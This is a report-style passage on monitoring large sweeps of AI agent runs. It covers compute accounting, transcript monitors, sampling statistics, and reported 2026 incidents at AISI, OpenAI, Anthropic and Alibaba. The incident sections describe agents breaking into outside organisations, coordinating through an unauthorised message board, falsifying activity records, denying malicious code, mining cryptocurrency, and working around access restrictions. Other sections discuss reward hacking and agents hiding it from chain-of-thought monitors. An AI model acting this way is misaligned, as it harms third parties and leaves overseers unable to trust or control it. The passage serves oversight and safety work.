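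Other discarded work does count. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights a model inherits. In population-based training, weak runs receive copies of stronger runs' weights, so the final model's total should include the earlier runs from which its weights descend.

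The guidelines don't settle whether the exemption covers automated sweeps. When a search program or an agent picks the settings and nobody studies the losing runs, those runs improve the final model without teaching a human anything. On a strict reading, the exemption wouldn't cover them, though the Commission may not have intended that, and its guidelines are not binding. The more research that agents do, the more computing this uncertainty affects.

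SB 53 uses a narrower compute total, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of the model. It doesn't mention separate experiments, so on a plain reading the total excludes discarded runs.

A developer could therefore run 1,000 experiments of 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations each, for a total of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, without any model reaching 10<sup>23</sup>. The thresholds may well apply to the language model that powers an agent, but they don't depend on how many runs the agent launches or what it does in them.

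### How much computing goes into experiments

Experiments account for a large part of what AI developers spend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) separately estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6% of that total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

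Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that published their spending before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, for periods between mid-2024 and September 2025. These estimates are quite uncertain, since one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Experiments tend to perform fewer operations per dollar than a final training run because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The estimates also don't separate sweeps from other research. At $2 per GPU-hour, a typical price in Epoch AI's estimate, Li's sweep would cost about $21,000, so $4.5 billion would pay for more than 200,000 sweeps of that size.

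The sums have grown since. Epoch AI reported projections that OpenAI's research and development computing would cost about $9 billion in 2025. It also reported that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The 2026 figure includes serving customers, so it can't be used to work out how much goes to experiments.

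## Reading transcripts with monitor models and by sampling

Compute logs can show that a run used more compute than it should have, but an overseer needs the transcript to learn what the agent did. People can't read every transcript in a large sweep, so some laboratories have language models read them all and pass the few that look serious to a person. People can also read a random sample, which works well when misbehaviour is common but badly when it is rare.

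### From a stored transcript to a human reviewer

Suppose an agent in a sweep finds a file of test answers and copies them into its submission. Software first has to save the transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes before it acts). A monitor model then reads the transcript, along with instructions on what to look for, and assigns a category, such as reward hacking, and a severity. Copying test answers might count as moderate, and breaking into another company's systems as severe. A person reviews cases above a chosen severity and decides whether the monitor was right and what to do.

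The monitor can check only what the software saved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in one investigation that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. The gaps came from container resets and early terminations. A sweep with early stopping could lose even more unless the software saves each step as it happens.

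Reading an agent's reasoning makes cheating much easier to detect. In the example, the agent's actions might show only that it opened a file and submitted a result, while its reasoning might mention that the file was the answer key. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading the chain of thought of o3-mini, a reasoning model, could reveal reward hacking far better than reading its actions and outputs alone.

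The monitor in that study, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore suggests that a cheap model could scan every transcript and send some to people, but cautions that one study doesn't show that every weaker model can oversee every stronger one. Laboratories still tend to use strong monitors for their own coding agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the monitor is a frontier model, sometimes set to reason as long as it can, and people review tens of cases a week.

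### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor, a version of GPT-5.4 Thinking, had read tens of millions of transcripts in five months. It had access to each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and finished its review within 30 minutes of the conversation's end.

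About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts over five months, or about 46 a week, which is few enough for people to look at each one. Many of these conversations were OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal over many steps.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a compliant approach. OpenAI found that its own prompt had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them. In a sweep, one badly worded prompt could cause the same behavior in hundreds of runs.

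The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had independently reported. That is a fairly easy test, because employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. In a separate test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the monitor made no mistakes, but OpenAI noted that this test is easier than real work in several respects.

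One reader of the announcement objected to using OpenAI's latest model to monitor agents that run on the same model, because a scheming model might not report other instances of itself. The OpenAI researcher who posted the announcement agreed that the company had to watch for such collusion and measure it. But the researcher thought the strongest models were still the best main monitors for now, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from an excessive focus on completing the task. OpenAI also has several monitors read each transcript, including older models.

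The reply is reasonable for the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI was finding, since an agent that cuts corners to finish its own task has no obvious reason to protect another agent. But the lack of reports from the monitor doesn't rule out collusion, because a colluding monitor would also have reported nothing. Adding older models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Small versions of the newest model may help less, because developers often train them on the larger model's outputs, which could give them the same faults.

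OpenAI said its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the rest was mostly in custom or local setups, but coverage depends on which traffic is counted. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI extended its monitoring of research runs. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its Responses API, an interface for programs, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

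Neither estimate is specific to sweeps, but the lower one may apply better to a sweep over agents, because a script that launches hundreds of agents would probably call the models through an API.

The distribution of unmonitored runs also matters. Suppose a laboratory monitors 95% of its runs, and 10 runs in a sweep contain the same hack. If the unmonitored 5% are scattered at random, the monitor will almost certainly read at least one of the 10. If the 5% consist of entire sweeps launched from a custom setup, the monitor could miss all 10.

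### After a run, during it or before each action

OpenAI's March system read transcripts after the agent had finished. This is the cheapest approach, and it gives the monitor the full transcript, but it can't prevent any of the agent's actions. The 30 minutes also start only when the conversation ends. In a 16-hour run like those at Arcadia Impact, an action in the first hour could go unread for 15 hours.

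For short runs, the problem is that reviews can finish too late. In the earlier example of successive halving, the first round takes about six minutes and the second another 12. If reviews take 30 minutes, the software could finish both rounds before anyone learns that some of the surviving runs cheated. By then it would have ended honest runs that deserved those places, and the laboratory would have to run them again.

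Monitoring during a run reveals problems sooner. *Cadence* (2026), which is about guiding coding agents while they work, compares fixed rules with inspection by a language model. LivePlan, a rule-based system, sorts an agent's actions into expected phases of work to detect skipped phases and endless loops. Such rules miss errors that take an understanding of language to recognize, and someone has to adapt them to each new agent. A language model can read any agent's raw transcript, but if it checks at fixed intervals, as the system Wink does, it checks a healthy agent as often as one in trouble.

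People seldom do this kind of monitoring themselves. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time, and relied on glances or on checking the final output. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick. Many runs in a sweep are small and quick too, and there are far more of them.

A monitor can prevent an agent's actions only if it checks each one beforehand. The software holds the agent's command until the monitor approves it. OpenAI suggested in March that faster reviews might eventually make this possible. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, laboratories already use classifiers that can block actions by their most autonomous internal agents.

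If each check takes three seconds and an agent takes 100 actions, the checks add five minutes. That is trivial in a run of several days but nearly doubles a run of six minutes. False alarms also do more harm in a sweep. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, an honest run of 100 actions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) of at least one wrongful block. Across 1,000 honest runs, these blocks would interrupt about 95 and perhaps lower their scores for reasons unrelated to their settings.

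The cost depends mostly on how often the monitor rereads the same text. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and rereads everything so far at every step. Over the run, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million. A monitor that also starts from the beginning each time would read:

| When the monitor reads | Tokens read | Compared with the agent | Longest wait before it sees an action |
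|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the run | 100,000 | 2% | The rest of the run, plus the review |
| After every 10 steps | 550,000 | 11% | 10 steps, plus the review |
| Before every action | 5,050,000 | 100% | None, because the action waits |

These are only rough guides to cost. A smaller monitor costs less, as does one that reads only the new text, although the latter may lose earlier context. The monitor's own reasoning adds to the cost.

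Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work in August 2026, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The 21,730 evaluation runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, so the same overhead would have added about $8,000, or 37 cents a run. Paying someone $60 an hour to spend ten minutes reading each transcript would have cost about $217,000.

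### What a random sample can find

If *K* of the *N* runs in a sweep are bad and someone reads *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad run is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top counts the samples that contain only good runs, and the bottom counts all possible samples.

In the AISI evaluation, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Reading 31 randomly chosen transcripts would have given a reviewer a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. At ten minutes each, that takes about five hours. On average, the sample would contain only two or three of the 10, so a reviewer who finds one should search for the others.

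In another case from 2026, 6 runs out of 141,006 were bad. A sample of 31 would have had about a 0.13% chance of including one. Reaching 95% takes about 55,000 transcripts, which at ten minutes each would keep one person busy full time for more than four years. The reason is that for a small number of bad runs, the required sample is roughly a fixed fraction of the whole:

*n* ≈ *N* (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*K*</sup>).

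With six bad runs, the fraction is 39%, however large the batch.

The formula also requires readers to recognise every bad run they see. If they notice only 80% of them, the AISI sample has to grow from 31 to about 39.

If a laboratory reads 300 random transcripts from a sweep of 10,000 runs and finds nothing bad, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the runs are bad. That limit is useful for ordinary reward hacking, but it offers little reassurance if one bad run could mean a break-in at another company.

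Sampling transcripts from every configuration can catch problems that a random sample of the whole sweep would miss. Suppose 1,000 runs consist of 50 configurations with 20 runs each, and one configuration leads all 20 of its agents to cheat. A random sample of 50 transcripts has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Reading one transcript from each configuration also takes 50 transcripts, but is certain to include one. If only half the runs in that configuration cheat, the chances fall to about 40% for the random sample and 50% for one transcript per configuration. The advantage disappears if the bad runs are scattered evenly across configurations.

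Software can also choose which transcripts to read. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple statistical classifiers to pick out data for a reasoning model to evaluate. If a classifier like this placed five of the six bad runs among the most suspicious 1% of the 141,006 transcripts, reviewers would find those five by reading 1,410. But a classifier is best at finding what resembles past cases, so it makes sense to keep reading some transcripts at random in case agents do something new.

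### False alarms and second readings

A monitor model can read all 141,006 transcripts, but it has the same problem with false alarms as the telemetry classifiers. Suppose it catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It would flag about 141 good runs and 6 bad ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. This would still be much better than random sampling, since people could check all 147 flagged runs in about 25 hours.

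A second reading can shorten the list. Suppose another model rereads the 147 flagged transcripts, clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the genuine cases. About 14 false alarms and 5 genuine cases remain, which a person could check in just over three hours. But both models must now flag a bad run, so the chance of catching it falls from 95% to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but in a sweep it might. An ambiguous instruction can make normal behaviour look suspicious in hundreds of similar runs, and both models may well misread those runs in the same way. However, a person who understands the mistake can then dismiss the whole group at once.

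When people triage alarms by severity, they look at a possible break-in before a copied test answer, so if they run out of time, they have skipped the least serious cases. Triage does not reduce the number of false alarms, and a serious case that the monitor rates as minor may wait a long time.

Triage can also save compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. In general, the first layer of such a system has to use little compute because it covers the most traffic, and it should flag generously if later layers receive only what it flags. If a first filter passed on 2% of the good runs, a model that uses more compute would have about 2,800 transcripts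 to read instead of 141,006.

OpenAI's March system raised alarms at a far lower rate than the monitor in this example. Even if "tens of millions" meant only 10 million, 1,000 moderate alerts would be one for every 10,000 transcripts. At that rate, 141,006 runs would produce about 14 alerts. The rate could be this low because the monitor is accurate, or because it flags only blatant cases and misses more of the others. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how many cases it misses.

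Measuring the misses is hard because bad runs are rare. If the monitor missed only one of the six, people would have to read 95% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Developers can instead test the monitor on examples they already know are bad. If it catches 60 out of 60, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of similar cases. But cases invented for a test may be easier to spot than bad behavior by real agents.

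### Why monitors depend on honest reasoning

All these error rates can change if agents stop writing down what they are doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

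Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other runs.

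Suppose the 26% increase reflects the true number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model's reasoning would have mentioned 89 and omitted 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with about 80 mentioned and 46 omitted. A monitor that relied entirely on the reasoning would have shown a 10% fall in hacks, even though the true number had risen. A monitor that also reads actions would do better, but it would have lost its most useful evidence for the 46 omitted hacks.

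Earlier research had suggested the same. *CoT Monitoring* found that using a monitor's verdict as part of the training reward could improve a model under light optimization pressure. Under heavy pressure, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts, agents kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

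Sweeps could create similar pressure without any such penalty, though this is an inference from these results and Google did not test it. Suppose a team compares 20 training recipes and prefers the one whose model sets off the fewest alerts. One recipe produces a model that cheats 100 times and mentions it in its reasoning 89 times, while another produces a model that cheats 120 times but mentions it only 77 times. A monitor that depends on the reasoning would raise fewer alerts for the second recipe, so the team would choose the model that cheats more.

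Choosing once among 20 recipes probably applies much weaker pressure than a penalty at every step of training. The pressure would grow if a search program tried thousands of recipes, or if each winner became the starting point for further runs, as in population-based training.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a monitor's verdict out of anything that the model or a selection process optimises. It also warns that people can optimise against the monitor by hand if they treat an absence of warnings as a goal and gradually rewrite prompts and filters to achieve it.

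This advice is hard to follow strictly. If a monitor finds that the winning run copied the test answers, no sensible team will keep its score, but discarding the run favours runs whose cheating the monitor missed. A team could reduce this problem by using the alert only as a reason to investigate. It could then fix the leak, repeat every run, and rank the recipes on a fresh test that doesn't involve the monitor.

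## Batches of runs that went wrong in 2026, and what noticed them

Four published cases, none of them a hyperparameter sweep, show how misbehaviour in a large batch of runs has been detected. Three are sets of cyber evaluations that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026. In the fourth, which Alibaba researchers reported in December 2025, a model misused compute during reinforcement learning.

### AISI: an alarm, then a stop within an hour

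In late July, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks to compare a new test of hacking skills with an existing one. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, the first on 25 July.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

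On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

By then the behaviour had been going on for about three days. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious case. While the agent was still working, an outsider publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the agent denied it. AISI had no real-time monitor for the evaluation.

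The runs also affected each other through the open internet, even though they were in separate virtual machines. One agent left public messages for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused accounts that the first agent had created.

### OpenAI: three months from the first sign to the stop

In a much larger evaluation, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents the task of exploiting known software flaws, and some of them worked together to break into Hugging Face and other outside systems. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a Redwood Research employee.

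OpenAI later reconstructed a series of earlier signs, some of them from training runs:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package mirror | None until the later investigation |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to the cyber evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
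| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the mirror, and monitoring raises an alert | OpenAI rebuilds the mirror and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity linked to the mirror | Staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

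The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began two weeks later. The responders had already found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Such an alert may look normal during a cyber evaluation, since the agents are supposed to be attacking something. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's account contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misjudged the risk or followed a rule that needed changing.

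Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but when responders found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the mirror, the leaders still did not know how much the agents were coordinating. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

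*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. The evaluation continued until 19 July, when staff began stopping the runs after an alert that agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. In the hours before that, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

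If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, that alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have traced the intrusion, because its own investigation turned up the name of OpenAI's server.

### What the outside investigators could check

The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents come from two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response, so METR could not examine why the evaluation continued after 27 June.

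The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for use of the main message board, so they learned little about the tens of thousands of agents that never used it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although part of the total went on analysing the messages.

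Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could make deceptive behaviour seem more innocent than it was. They did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The transcripts were missing some activity, and in at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had also deliberately created false records of what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither explains the difference.

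OpenAI and METR also disagree about what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had not fooled it by 13 July, so their scores probably gave nobody a reason to investigate.

### Anthropic: nothing until a review of old transcripts

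OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to complete a fictional exercise. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

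According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. When an agent published malicious software in a public repository, the repository's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the run only from its own review.

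In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident from that set, which brings the total to seven runs and moves the first known break-in back to January, about seven months before anyone noticed it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This kind of scan can miss an agent that cheats inside a sealed sandbox, because its transcript may show no sign of internet access.

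### Alibaba: a firewall alarm during training

ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency, also made unauthorised connections to other systems during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting.

The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. *Let It Flow* gives no date, number of runs or time to containment, so readers cannot tell how long the mining lasted or how much compute it used.

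### What noticed the problem in each case

| Case | Runs | First known misbehaviour | First signal | Who saw it and what they decided | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122, of which 10 affected | 25 July | Unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July | Security and evaluation staff stopped everything | Within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands, with about 1,200 agents on the message board | 20 April, in earlier runs | Sighting by an internal team in late May | On-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | 22 days after the June alert; five and a half hours after the July one |
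| Anthropic | 141,006 in the first review; seven affected in all | January | Review of old transcripts from 23 July | Reviewers stopped all cyber evaluations | Same day, but long after the first break-ins |
| Alibaba | Not given | Not given | Firewall alerts | The training team first suspected a conventional security problem | Not given |

On this evidence, infrastructure alarms and later reviews detected most of the problems. None of the four organisations reports that a score, an experiment tracker or a scheduler's job log gave the first clue. The one possible exception is the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May, because OpenAI does not say how the team found it.

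The cases provide much less evidence about how well transcript monitoring works, because hardly anyone was using it on these runs. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on employees' coding agents. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

Later tests of whether monitors would have caught these incidents gave mixed results. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably catch such behaviour. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Both companies tested on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than finding new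 ones.

Transcripts were still essential for working out what had happened. AISI and Alibaba learned from an alarm which machines to look at, then used the agents' records to explain the traffic. Alibaba could match the alarm to the records because both had timestamps. METR's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and could check their method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A laboratory that wants to investigate a sweep later should therefore save the time of every tool call, which takes almost no storage.

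The four cases probably also overstate the share of all misbehaviour that infrastructure alarms catch. These alarms detect agents that cross a network boundary or overload a service, and those incidents are the most likely to harm outsiders and become public. If a monitor stops an agent after its first suspicious command, there may be nothing to publish.

### How far the cases apply to sweeps

The four cases may overstate the risk in sweeps, because three of them were tests of hacking. The agents had instructions to attack something, and the evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. An agent tuning a learning rate has far less reason to break into another company. OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that running a model with the instructions and software from its Codex product cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1%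 of the usual rate.

But the trouble at OpenAI started in May with training tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database, not with a hacking test. Those tasks led agents to attack the mirror and start the message board. Nobody had asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency either. Missing safeguards and hostile instructions can explain why the later incidents were so serious, but they don't explain these early ones.

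Impossible tasks better explain some of the behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

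Anthropic's configuration mistake is also only a partial excuse. In July, the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It took a harsher view in September, after its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

If a team sweeps over 50 agent configurations using the same set of tasks, one impossible task can cause trouble in all 50. An agent tuning a network rarely faces an impossible task, but it would if someone told it to reach a score that no honest method can achieve.

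The settings a sweep varies can also change the risk of misbehavior. Agents at OpenAI were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. A sweep might compare several reasoning limits, or a plain prompt with one that tells the agent to stay within bounds. Agents in some configurations could misbehave far more often than in others, and an average across the sweep would hide this.

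Sweeps also run many copies of one model at once, which can make cooperation easier. METR found that OpenAI's agents formed teams with "exact duplicates" working on the same task. A sweep that repeats each configuration with several seeds creates such duplicates by design.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a list of permitted destinations would have missed OpenAI's message board, because the agents were allowed to contact the mirror. A rule that let agents only read from the mirror could have caught the messages, if the log distinguished reads from writes.

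One reason for optimism is that an agent in a six-minute run has much less time to find a way out than these agents had. Anthropic's seven runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, and many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days. This does not apply to an agent that directs a sweep, which may work all night or for weeks.

We can't estimate from these cases how often agents in a sweep will misbehave. AISI found serious misbehaviour in one run in 12, and Anthropic's first review found it in about one in 23,500. Other batches may contain none. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but an initial scan can miss something, as Anthropic's first search did.

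Infrastructure alarms might work better against network scanning in a hyperparameter sweep than in a hacking test, because scanning would look out of place in a sweep and staff would have less reason to dismiss an alert as part of the exercise. But an agent can train on the test answers or edit the scoring code without sending anything across the network. The cheating attempts by Anthropic's automated researchers are much closer to what could happen in an agent-directed sweep, and the company found the 39 attempts by having a model read the transcripts afterwards.

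## What laboratories do now, and what it would catch

Since the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have extended their monitoring from employees' coding agents to many training and evaluation runs. Both have also published rules on who receives an alert and when someone should stop a run. Neither company mentions sweeps in describing these measures. Most of the evidence on how well the measures work comes from the companies themselves.

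### OpenAI

In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. Its March figure of more than 99.9% coverage was a share of internal coding traffic, which excluded evaluation batches. OpenAI had monitored many of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs before July, but it did not run such monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack.

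Suppose a company has 10 million coding conversations and a million transcripts from evaluations that nobody monitors. It could truthfully report 99.9% coverage of coding while leaving about 9% of all its transcripts unread.

OpenAI's August rule requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra models, it covers all tool use. The rule doesn't cover a sweep over agents built on a weaker model, however many runs the sweep has, though OpenAI eventually wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Weaker agents are less likely to break into another company's systems, but they can still cheat.

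The monitors look for cheating and reward hacking as well as sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass security. They could therefore catch an agent that copies test answers inside its sandbox.

OpenAI expects its system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

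If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor flagged it. In the earlier example of successive halving, the software could finish three rounds in that hour and end 702 of the 729 runs.

The pause rule may matter more than the extra monitoring. The 27 June alert was genuine, so under this rule on-call staff should have paused the evaluation, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI was still writing its severity criteria in August and planned to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs.

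In August OpenAI was still building tools to halt every evaluation run of a given type, agent or task at once. A sweep needs a tool like this, because pausing one run achieves little if 999 others share the same faulty task. Another planned tool would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page, and OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown would be faster, but one false alarm could then stop a whole sweep. The 18 reinforcement-learning runs in the earlier example produce 180,000 transcripts in total, so a monitor that raised one false severe alarm per 100,000 transcripts would raise about two false alarms across those runs.

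OpenAI's plan for reinforcement learning sets separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run. A modest amount of cheating could therefore continue until a run ends.

OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but the company had already used the incident to improve the monitor.

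### Anthropic

Anthropic said on 31 August that a classifier now monitors its internal cyber evaluations in real time. If an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. The environments still paused at that point were awaiting a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

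Anthropic describes this classifier as detecting escapes, so it would probably not flag an agent that finds the answer key in its own folder.

Anthropic already monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but its software generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it extended this offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

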